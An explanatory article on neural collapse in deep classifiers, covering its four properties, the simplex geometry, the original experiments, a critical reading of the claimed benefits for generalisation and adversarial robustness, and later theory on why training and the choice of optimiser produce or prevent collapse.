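# Neural collapse, generalisation and adversarial robustness: does the simplex geometry explain either?

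## What is neural collapse, and what benefits were claimed for it?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in the last layer of a neural network during long training on a classification task. The network's internal representations of all training examples of one class, such as pictures of cats, shrink towards a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out evenly around their common centre. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern and described it in a wide range of image classifiers in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They also claimed that it makes networks more accurate on new data and harder to fool. Other groups have also found the pattern, but the claimed benefits remain in dispute. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the link to generalisation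 as "muddled".

In a deep classifier, a stack of layers turns an input $x$, such as an image, into a feature vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers. A linear classifier on top of the stack has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. It gives class $c$ the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the stack and the linear classifier together to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector over the training examples of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training examples.

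Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share on new examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, bounded by a radius in a stated norm and chosen to make the network err. A network is more robust when an attacker needs a larger change to make it err.

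Training error can reach zero while the loss is still well above it, since cross-entropy approaches zero only as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Papyan and colleagues call training after the error reaches zero the terminal phase, and practitioners routinely train far into it. Their 2020 study found that a network's features nearly always settle into the same arrangement in this phase. This was surprising because a modern network has enough parameters to fit its training set in many ways, so a statistician might expect an arbitrary arrangement that differs between datasets and architectures.

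### The four properties and how to measure them

Papyan and colleagues split the pattern into four parts, NC1 to NC4.

NC1, variability collapse, is the convergence of the features of each class to their class mean. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th training example of class $c$. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ averages the spread around the class means, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ averages the spread of the class means around the global mean:

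$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

The short statement of NC1 is $\Sigma_W \to 0$. Taken literally, that would be a poor yardstick. Halve every feature and double the classifier's weights, and the network gives exactly the same answers, though $\Sigma_W$ has fallen to a quarter. What Papyan and colleagues plotted was therefore a ratio,

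$$\tfrac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

in which $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse: the inverse in those directions in which the class means differ, and zero in all others. The ratio is noise over signal, and rescaling the features leaves it unchanged. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, later put the ratio into the definition itself and wrote NC1 as $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W \to 0$.

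Much of the theoretical work uses a different ratio, the class-distance-normalised variance (CDNV), which Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced because it is easier to handle in proofs. It compares two classes at a time:

$$V(i,j) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_i + \operatorname{Var}_j}{2\,\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the mean squared distance of class $i$'s features from $\mu_i$. If two classes each have variance 1 and their means lie 10 apart, the CDNV is $2/200 = 0.01$. Collapse on the training set means that the average over all pairs goes to zero. Galanti and colleagues call this essentially the same definition as the original, which is right for most purposes, but the two can come apart. Because the pseudoinverse is zero outside the directions that separate the class means, any spread of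 the features in the remaining directions adds nothing to the trace ratio. It counts in full towards the CDNV.

NC1 describes a limit that real networks do not reach. Han and colleagues found that $\Sigma_W$ kept its full rank throughout their experiments, so it never became the zero matrix. Some researchers doubt that features collapse even approximately. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that features measured in deep networks and in a visual area of the brain do not support collapse to one point per class. The amount of collapse depends on the network, the length of training and the examples used to measure it. Han and colleagues saw it proceed much more slowly on fresh test examples.

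NC2, the simplex geometry, concerns the class means alone. After subtraction of the global mean they become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle:

$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert - \lVert\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rVert \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}\quad (c \neq c').$$

Papyan and colleagues tracked it with three numbers: the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs, and the average distance of the cosines from $-1/(C-1)$. All three should go to zero. The same numbers apply to the classifier's weight vectors.

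NC3, self-duality, ties the classifier to the features. Stack the centred class means as the columns of a matrix $\dot M$ and the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$. Then

$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{\dot M}{\lVert \dot M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F \to 0,$$

so that up to one common scale factor each class's weights point along its own class mean. ($\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.) Nothing in the architecture forces this. The weights are parameters and the means are averages of data, and before training they have no particular relation.

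NC4, the nearest-class-mean rule, is a statement about decisions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c \;\to\; \arg\min_{c}\ \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert .$$

NC4 is measured as the share of examples on which the two rules disagree. Papyan and colleagues computed it on test images, using class means from the training set. Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) computes it on the training examples instead, as a sanity check, so an NC4 figure means little unless the reader knows which examples were used. A low figure does not show that the network is accurate, because both rules can pick the same wrong class.

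Kothapalli's review condenses NC2 into a single number as well. With the normalised, centred class means as the rows of a matrix $M$, it is

$$\left\lVert \frac{MM^\top}{\lVert MM^\top\rVert_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}\left(I-\tfrac1C \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)\right\rVert_F ,$$

and replacing the first $M$ in each product by the classifier matrix $W$ gives the matching number for NC3. The four properties are not four independent discoveries, since Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 entail the other two whenever the classifier is optimal for the features it receives.

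### The simplex

The figure that NC2 describes is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. In its standard position its points are the columns of

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the $C\times C$ identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Rotating the figure, enlarging it or placing it in a space of more dimensions does not change its status as a simplex ETF. For three classes the first column is roughly $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$ and the others are the same numbers in a different order. Each has length 1, and the inner product of any two is $-1/2$.

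An inner product of $-1/2$ between unit vectors means an angle of 120 degrees, so three class means form an equilateral triangle around the global mean. Four class means form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, as in the CIFAR10 image set, the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is 96.4 degrees. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the angle is 90.06 degrees, almost a right angle, so Han and colleagues describe the class means as tending towards orthogonality when $C$ is large.

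The value $-1/(C-1)$ is the smallest possible cosine for $C$ unit vectors that all meet at the same angle $\theta$, because the squared length of their sum, $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, cannot be negative. The cosine reaches this minimum when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means sum to zero if the classes have equal numbers of examples, because the global mean is then the average of the class means. So once the centred means have equal lengths and equal angles, those angles must be the widest possible. The empirical finding in NC2 is that the lengths and angles are equal, and the "maximal separation" that people often quote follows from that equality and the centring.

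The $C$ vectors of the simplex span exactly $C-1$ dimensions. They span at most $C-1$ because they sum to zero, which makes each vector minus the sum of the others. To see that they span no fewer, consider the matrix of their inner products, which has ones on the diagonal and $-1/(C-1)$ elsewhere. Its eigenvalue is zero for the all-ones vector and $C/(C-1)$ in the $C-1$ directions orthogonal to it, so its rank is $C-1$. For example, three equally spaced directions need two dimensions, and ten need nine. Standard classifiers usually have more feature dimensions than classes, so the simplex fits.

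### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image networks, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. They matched each network's depth to the difficulty of the data. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of examples, so they discarded part of MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet (keeping 600 images per class for ImageNet). They did not use data augmentation (random crops or flips of the training images) or dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

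The researchers trained the networks conventionally, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Training lasted 350 epochs (passes through the training set), or 300 on ImageNet. They divided the learning rate, or step size, by ten after one third of the run and again after two thirds (on ImageNet, after one half and three quarters). For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 25 starting learning rates (ten on ImageNet) and kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch. They trained 480 networks in all, and the published results come from 21 of them. They took the terminal phase to begin at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images sometimes make a perfect score unattainable.

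The geometry appeared clearly across the grid of networks and datasets. The lengths became more equal, the cosines moved towards $-1/(C-1)$, the classifier aligned with the class means, and the within-class spread kept shrinking long after training error had stopped falling. To assess the benefits, Papyan and colleagues compared each network at the epoch of zero training error with the same network at the last epoch. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at both epochs, in that order.

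| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
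| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50 across all 21. Three cases (VGG and DenseNet on STL10, VGG on ImageNet) gained close to three points each, and without them the mean drops to about 0.1. All three declines were on the two datasets with the most classes, and the largest, 2.66 points for DenseNet on ImageNet, is nearly as big as the best gain. Papyan and colleagues described test accuracy as "improving steadily", which somewhat overstates the results in this table.

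Many of the differences are also small enough for chance to matter. There was only one run per learning rate, so the table gives no estimate of how much accuracy varies between repeated runs. On CIFAR10, which has 10,000 test images, DenseNet's gain of 0.05 points amounts to five images. The choice of learning rate also biases the comparison in favour of the claim. Test error at any one epoch is partly luck, so keeping the best of 25 runs by last-epoch test error tends to select runs that were lucky at the last epoch, without a similar benefit to accuracy at the zero-error epoch. The published numbers don't show how much of the median 0.35-point gain this bias explains.

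To measure robustness, Papyan and colleagues drew 100 test images for each pairing and ran DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's classification. Their score was the length of that change divided by the length of the image, averaged over the images. Between the zero-error epoch and the last epoch, the score rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452, and they reported that most of the improvement during training came in the terminal phase. A mean ten times the median indicates that a minority of the networks accounted for most of the average increase.

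Han and colleagues repeated both comparisons in 2022 with the squared-error loss (MSE) in place of cross-entropy, using the same tuning procedure. Accuracy rose in 14 of 15 cases, by a median of 0.96 points and a mean of 1.83. The comparison left out CIFAR100 and ImageNet, where the squared loss needs an extra scaling trick. Accuracy had fallen on those two datasets in the earlier experiments, so the new result may be less strong than it looks. ResNet and DenseNet on STL10 stood out for slow or irregular convergence to the collapsed state, but their accuracy still rose by 1.21 and 1.67 points, both above the median.

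The robustness score rose by a median of 0.1762 and a mean of 0.9278 in the squared-loss networks, which is odd. Subtracting an image from itself is a perturbation of relative size 1 and always leaves the same blank input, which the network puts into one class. For every image it had put into another class, roughly nine in ten on a ten-class problem, the smallest successful perturbation can therefore have relative size 1 at most. Yet the mean and median over 15 networks imply that the top seven rose by an average of at least about 1.8. If the figures are plain differences in the score, as the accuracy figures are, DeepFool cannot have been finding the smallest perturbations in those networks, and part of the measured robustness comes from a search that was no longer working well. The 2020 figures don't exceed this limit, but the same arithmetic implies that their top ten networks rose by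 an average of nearly half the length of the image, which is a lot for a quantity that ought to be small.

### What Papyan, Han and Donoho claimed

Papyan and colleagues worded the claim differently across the 2020 paper, and the different versions need different evidence. In the abstract, they wrote that the geometry "confers important benefits", namely better generalisation, robustness and interpretability. That is a causal claim, and the announcement of Donoho's lecture in the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar* repeats it word for word. In the introduction, they wrote more cautiously that convergence to the structure tends to happen at the same time as the improvements, which is a statement about timing. In the conclusion, they used causal language again, describing collapse as "aiding" performance, and hypothesised that the benefits of training heavily overparameterised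 networks to zero error are directly related to neural collapse.

They expected robustness to rise as the network neared the simplex, because a simplex ETF stretches all the directions it spans by the same factor, and matrices with that property do not amplify small disturbances much. They then measured robustness and found that it did rise. Because they had predicted this result, it deserves more credit than a pattern noticed afterwards. For test accuracy, they proved that the simplex is the best placement of class means when the features carry a little random noise. The proof assumes that each image's features are its class mean plus a little noise, and does not address whether this holds for unseen images.

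The experiments support the claim about timing, with three exceptions. They cannot support the causal claim, because a network at its last epoch differs from the same network at the zero-error epoch in much more than its geometry. It has had many more updates, and its loss is lower. Its learning rate may have dropped by a factor of ten or a hundred, and a lower rate can improve test accuracy by itself because the weights stop jittering from step to step. The sizes of its weights have also changed, because minimising the cross-entropy tends to enlarge them, by increasing the scores, while weight decay shrinks them.

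These quantities can change independently of the geometry. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer in a network that classifies every training example correctly lowers its training loss but leaves its features, predictions and test error unchanged. In ordinary training, however, the geometry and these quantities all change as the number of epochs grows, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them caused the gain. An important candidate is the margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores its nearest rival. Papyan and colleagues built on a theorem by Soudry and others that, for fixed features that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent on the cross-entropy drives the classifier towards the largest possible margin. A growing margin might improve accuracy and robustness whether or not the class means form a simplex.

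The geometry also converged in the three networks whose accuracy fell, so collapse is evidently not enough to guarantee a gain in accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet might have dropped further without collapse, but the 2020 study can't test this because it includes no network that trained equally long without collapsing.

Han and colleagues, from the original team, later listed the relationship between collapse and generalisation among their open questions, to be settled by careful experiments they had not yet done. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, the team described predicting a network's test performance and adversarial robustness from its collapse as future work.

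## Why does training produce a simplex?

Papyan and colleagues gave the first explanation when they reported the discovery of neural collapse. They proved that a simplex is the best arrangement of class means when features are slightly noisy. Their proof assumes that the noise around each class mean is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that no class mean is longer than 1. Without this cap, one could reduce errors simply by moving the means further apart. The best arrangement of the $C$ means is the one that lets a linear classifier make the fewest errors as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero.

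When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all errors are confusions between the closest classes. If two means lie a distance $d$ apart, the noise has to carry a feature vector more than $d/2$ towards the wrong mean, and the probability of that falls off like $\exp(-d^2/8\sigma^2)$. The best arrangement is therefore the one with the largest minimum distance. The squared distances over all pairs obey

$$\sum_{c<c'}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2 \;=\; C\sum_c\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2-\Big\lVert\sum_c\mu_c\Big\rVert^2 \;\le\; C^2 .$$

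There are $C(C-1)/2$ pairs, so the average squared distance is at most $2C/(C-1)$, and so is the smallest. The smallest squared distance reaches this bound only if every mean has length 1, the means sum to zero and all the distances are equal. Those conditions describe a simplex ETF. The error probability then falls like $\exp(-\beta/\sigma^2)$ with $\beta = C/(4(C-1))$, and Papyan and colleagues proved that no other arrangement achieves this rate.

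The simplex's advantage over simpler arrangements can be slight. Class means at right angles to each other have $d^2=2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, compared with $\beta = 0.278$ for a ten-class simplex. At $\sigma=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 16 times smaller for the simplex, but both factors are below one in ten billion. With 1,000 classes at the same noise level, the two factors differ by only 2.5 per cent. The noise argument is therefore a good reason to spread the classes out, but when there are many classes it gives little reason to prefer an exact simplex to right angles.

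The argument also leaves out training. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training set, and the argument does not show that lowering this loss leads to the arrangement that tolerates noise best.

### The unconstrained features model

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) leaves out the network, because a modern network has so many parameters that it can map its training examples almost anywhere in feature space. The paper instead treats the feature vector of each training example as a free variable, which gradient descent adjusts directly, together with the linear classifier. The problem then depends on the training examples only through their labels.

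Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version close to ordinary training, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. For $n$ examples in each of $C$ classes, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wh_{i,c}+b,\;c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

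over the classifier weights $W$, the biases $b$ and the matrix $H$ of all feature vectors. Practitioners apply weight decay to the weights of every layer and never to the features. Zhu and colleagues defend the substitution on the ground that small weights force small features when the inputs are bounded, and in their experiments both kinds of penalty produced similar collapse. The layer-peeled model of Fang and others, also from 2021, caps the norms of the weights and features where Zhu and colleagues penalise them.

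They prove that if the feature space has at least $C$ dimensions, every global minimiser of this objective is a collapsed simplex.

Variability collapse (NC1) takes little work to derive. With $W$ and $b$ fixed, the feature vector $h$ of one example of class $c$ affects only two terms of the loss, the example's own cross-entropy and its own penalty $\tfrac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$. The cross-entropy is convex in $h$ and the penalty is strictly convex, so exactly one $h$ minimises their sum. This minimisation problem is the same for every example of class $c$. At the minimum, all examples of a class therefore share a single feature vector $h_c$, which is NC1.

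To find the arrangement of these vectors, write $m_{cj}$ for the margin of class $c$ over class $j$, the score of the correct class minus the score of class $j$. The loss on class $c$ is $\log\big(1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{-m_{cj}}\big)$. This function is convex, so for a given average margin $\bar m$ the loss is lowest when all margins are equal. Averaged over the classes, the loss is at least

$$\log\!\big(1+(C-1)e^{-\bar m}\big), \qquad \bar m=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c\langle w_c-\bar w,\;h_c\rangle ,$$

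where $\bar w$ is the average weight vector. The biases have dropped out because each one enters the sum as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign.

A larger average margin lowers the bound on the loss, but the lengths of the vectors limit the margin. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square length of the weight vectors times that of the feature vectors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\bar m\le Cr/(C-1)$. Equality requires that the weight vectors sum to zero and that $h_c=\alpha w_c$ for every class $c$, with the same constant $\alpha>0$, the property called self-duality (NC3).

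Equal margins then fix the angles between the weight vectors. They force the biases to be equal, so $\alpha\lVert w_c\rVert^2-\alpha\langle w_j,w_c\rangle$ must have the same value $m$ for every pair $j\neq c$. Since the other weight vectors sum to $-w_c$, summing over all $j\neq c$ gives $C\alpha\lVert w_c\rVert^2=(C-1)m$, so all the weight vectors have the same length. Substituting this length back into the condition gives a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ for every pair, so the vectors form a simplex.

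With ten classes, the loss at the simplex is $\log(1+9e^{-10r/9})$, which is about 0.034 at $r=5$ and 0.00013 at $r=10$. If the weights and features had the same lengths but were at right angles, the margins would be only $r$, and the losses would be about 0.059 and 0.00041. The simplex therefore cuts the loss to about a third at $r=10$. With 1,000 classes, the reduction at the same $r$ is only about one per cent, so the loss, like the noise argument, barely favours a simplex over right angles when there are many classes.

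Weight decay determines how large $r$ becomes. For a given $r$, the smallest penalty achievable by dividing the length between weights and features is $\kappa r$, with $\kappa=C\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. Minimising the loss plus this penalty over $r$ gives a classifier that assigns the wrong classes a total probability of $(C-1)\kappa/C$. If $\kappa=0.01$ and $C=10$, that is 0.9 per cent, and $r$ is about 6.2. With no weight decay there is no minimum, because longer vectors always lower the loss. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the penalty outweighs any gain from separating the classes, so the best $r$ is zero and all the features sit at the origin.

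Knowing where the minimum lies explains little if training gets stuck elsewhere, so Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when the feature space has more than $C$ dimensions, the objective has no local minima other than the collapsed simplexes. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, from which the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points. The proof treats the product $WH$ as a single matrix, which turns the two norm penalties into a penalty on the sum of its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions) and makes the problem convex in $WH$.

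Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 with three different optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss. All three produced collapse, which led them to conclude that the loss function and overparameterisation matter more for collapse than the optimiser does. They also fixed the classifier as a simplex from the start and cut the feature dimension to the number of classes. This saved over 20 per cent of memory on ResNet18, and test accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training, which produces a simplex classifier anyway.

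### How squared-loss training reaches the simplex

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since collapse also appears in models without it. Mixon and colleagues used the squared loss with no penalty. Their model has many solutions with zero loss, and most of them are not collapsed, because adding a component orthogonal to all the weight vectors to any feature vector leaves its scores unchanged. In their account, a small initialisation leads training towards collapse in place of the penalty.

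Near the origin, the equations of gradient descent are almost linear. Mixon and colleagues solved the linear version and found that one part of the weights and features grows exponentially while the rest stays bounded. In the growing part, each feature vector is already proportional to its class's weight vector, and the weight vectors sum to zero. If training starts exactly in that aligned state, it stays there, and every eigenvalue $\rho$ of $WW^\top$ follows

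$$\rho'(t)=2\rho(t)\big(\sqrt n-\rho(t)\big).$$

This is the equation of logistic growth. Any eigenvalue that starts above zero ends at $\sqrt n$. When $C-1$ eigenvalues are equal and the last is zero, the weight vectors form a simplex. The proof doesn't cover the transition from the approximate early stage to the exactly aligned state. For that, Mixon and colleagues relied on simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions. Runs that started nearer the origin came closer to collapse.

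Han and colleagues connected the squared loss to networks that people train in practice. For any set of features, a formula gives the linear classifier with the lowest squared loss, called the least-squares classifier. They split a network's loss into the loss it would have with this classifier and the excess caused by its own classifier being different. In their 15 combinations of network and dataset, the excess became negligible from an early epoch onwards. They call the set of states in which the excess is exactly zero the central path. On this path, the classifier is always the best one for the current features, so only the features remain to be explained.

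The loss on the central path splits again into two parts. The first measures how far the predictions at the class means are from the correct labels, and it is zero when the means and weights form a common simplex. The second measures how much the spread within each class affects the scores. The first part shrank faster in the experiments, so the classes moved apart early and most of the remaining training compressed each class.

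For the later stage Han and colleagues derived exact equations. Predictions on the central path do not change if one stretches or skews the feature space by an invertible matrix, because the least-squares classifier makes up for the change. One may therefore use coordinates in which the within-class noise has the same size in every direction. In these coordinates, the matrix of centred class means, $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\dot M$, is a signal-to-noise ratio. Each of its $C-1$ non-zero singular values $\omega_j$ gives the separation of the classes in one direction relative to the noise, and each follows

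$$c_1\log\omega_j(t)+c_2\,\omega_j(t)^2+c_3\,\omega_j(t)^4=a_j+t ,$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the same positive constants for all directions and only $a_j$ depends on the starting point.

This equation implies both NC1 and the simplex. As $t$ grows, the fourth power dominates and every $\omega_j$ grows like $(t/c_3)^{1/4}$. The signal therefore grows without bound relative to the noise, which is NC1. The head start $a_j$ also matters less over time. If two directions begin 100 time units apart, then after 10,000 units their $\omega_j$ differ by only about a quarter of one per cent. The singular values therefore approach equality, and equal singular values mean a simplex. The fourth root also makes progress slow, since doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes sixteen times as long, which fits the finding that real networks approach collapse without ever reaching it.

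The result needs strong assumptions. The features are again free variables, weight decay is zero, and the equations describe a modified gradient descent that resets the noise to unit size at every moment. The networks in the experiments, however, used ordinary SGD with weight decay and batch normalisation (rescaling of activations within each batch). Han and colleagues did not resolve what roles these play.

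### Bringing back depth and data

A real network has many layers, and its features depend on its inputs. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, lists several proofs that model some of this structure: end-to-end results for wide networks, and proofs by Súkeník and others that collapse is optimal in ResNets and transformers, assuming regularisation such as weight decay. For the networks they cover, these results answer the objection that real features are not free variables. However, a proof that collapse is optimal does not describe how training reaches it. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, note that an account of how collapse emerges in different types of layer is missing.

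Depth also creates a difficulty for the simplex itself. The unconstrained features model has one weight matrix on top of the free features. A deeper version has several, and applying weight decay to each of them favours a product of low rank.

Without the nonlinearities, the scores are a product of $L$ matrices, counting the free features as one of them. If the product has singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the smallest possible total penalty is proportional to $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$. For $L=2$ this is the ordinary sum of the singular values. As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches zero, and each non-zero singular value adds nearly the same amount to the sum, whatever its size. The penalty then depends mostly on the number of dimensions the scores use, and a simplex needs $C-1$ of them.

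Ten classes could instead sit at equal intervals around a circle, which needs only two dimensions. Neighbours on the circle are 36 degrees apart, so its singular values must be about 26 times as large as those of the simplex to give every pair of classes at least the same margin. In units where the simplex has a penalty of 9, the circle's penalty with $L$ matrices is $2\times 26.2^{2/L}$, which is 52 for two matrices, 10.2 for four and 7.4 for five. With five or more matrices, the circle has a smaller penalty than the simplex and a training loss no higher, so the simplex cannot be the global minimum of this linear model.

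The objection applies to NC2 but not to NC1. With all the weight matrices fixed, the features of every example in a class still solve the same strictly convex problem, so they still converge to one point. The objection also does not apply to two classes, because a two-class simplex has only one dimension and no arrangement that separates the classes can have fewer. This is consistent with Rangamani and Unal's account of the theory for nonlinear layers, which says that collapse at every layer is optimal in the deep model for binary classification, but that it is unclear whether this holds for more classes.

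Trained networks with ten or more classes still form simplexes in their last layer, even though a low-rank arrangement may have a lower objective. This could happen if the simplex is a local minimum that gradient descent reaches more easily from an ordinary starting point. If so, simplexes are common because of the path training takes, and a proof about global minima cannot explain why they form.

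Features may form a simplex because they copy the geometry of their targets, which in classification are mutually exclusive labels. When the classes are equally frequent, the covariance matrix of the one-hot labels (a one for the correct class, zeros elsewhere) is proportional to $I-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, the same matrix that defines the simplex. Regression gives some independent evidence for this explanation. Rangamani and Unal tested fully connected networks and ResNets on continuous targets, such as the speed and steering angle of a simulated car. They found that in the layers near the output, including some below the last, the features lay almost entirely in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target, and their similarity structure closely matched that of the targets. They also report that this required weight decay.

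### When collapse appears and when it fails to

Whether collapse occurs seems to depend on the optimiser, contrary to the 2021 view that nearly any optimiser will produce it. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,900 training runs of ResNet9 and VGG9 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with six optimisers and a grid of learning rates, momentum values and weight decays. SGD and Adam produced collapse, but AdamW did not, though it is a close relative of Adam and the usual choice for transformers.

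Adam and AdamW apply weight decay at different points. Adam adds the term $\lambda W$ to the gradient and then rescales the total (coupled weight decay). AdamW rescales only the gradient and shrinks the weights separately (decoupled weight decay). To show why this difference matters, Zhao and colleagues track a quantity they call NC0, the squared length of the sum of the class weight vectors, divided by $C$. The weight vectors of a simplex sum to zero, so NC0 should go to zero under collapse.

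With cross-entropy, an example with features $h$ contributes the gradient $(p_j-y_j)h$ to the weights of class $j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is one for the correct class and zero otherwise. The probabilities and the labels each add up to one, so these contributions sum to zero across the classes. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged. Only weight decay changes this sum, and Zhao and colleagues proved that NC0 falls to zero exponentially under SGD with weight decay.

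Rescaling each gradient entry separately destroys the cancellation. In the extreme case, the method keeps only the signs. The entries 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, but their signs sum to −1. Zhao and colleagues proved for the unconstrained features model that such a method, with decoupled decay, leaves NC0 at a positive constant. With coupled decay, NC0 first rises but eventually vanishes if the learning rate falls to zero. This is because a coupled method can stop only where the loss gradient plus $\lambda W$ is zero, and summing that equation over the classes shows that the weight vectors also sum to zero.

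NC0 is an imperfect test because it is an absolute length, whereas NC3 compares weights and class means after dividing each by its overall size. If the weights grow without limit, a constant NC0 becomes negligible beside them and collapse remains possible. This exception does not apply to the sign-based method with decoupled decay, because its weights cannot grow beyond about $1/\lambda$, but it does apply to training without weight decay, where cross-entropy drives the weights towards infinity. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ji and others in which a free-features model collapses with no weight decay, so they claim only that weight decay is essential in practical training runs of finite length.

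Their final measurements for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST also make it harder to divide optimisers into those that produce collapse and those that do not. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

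Under AdamW, NC1 still fell by 97 per cent from its value at the start of training, so the features contracted a great deal, but their final relative spread was five times that under Adam. SGDW, which is SGD with decoupled decay, did slightly worse than AdamW on NC1 and NC3, even though the theorem guarantees that NC0 vanishes under it. Part of the gap between SGD and SGDW may be due to the effective strength of the decay. Coupled decay accumulates through the momentum term, so at a momentum of 0.9 it acts about ten times as strongly as decoupled decay with the same nominal setting. A difference in strength is less likely to explain the gap between Adam and AdamW, since AdamW had the higher NC0 and NC3 across a range of weight decays.

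Two of the runs used the same weight decay and differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9). They reached nearly identical training loss, but their collapse measurements differed considerably. Training loss therefore does not determine the geometry, so researchers can in principle compare networks that fit their data equally well but have collapsed to different degrees.

Rupa studied when collapse sets in, counting a network as collapsed once its within-class variance fell below one per cent of its between-class variance, with looser cut-offs for some networks. Cross-entropy alone did not meet this criterion. With Adam and a gradually falling learning rate, the ratio stayed above 7.6 per cent for 600 epochs, although training accuracy had been 100 per cent since epoch 10. Rupa therefore switched from cross-entropy to the squared loss after 200 epochs, and most of the networks then collapsed.

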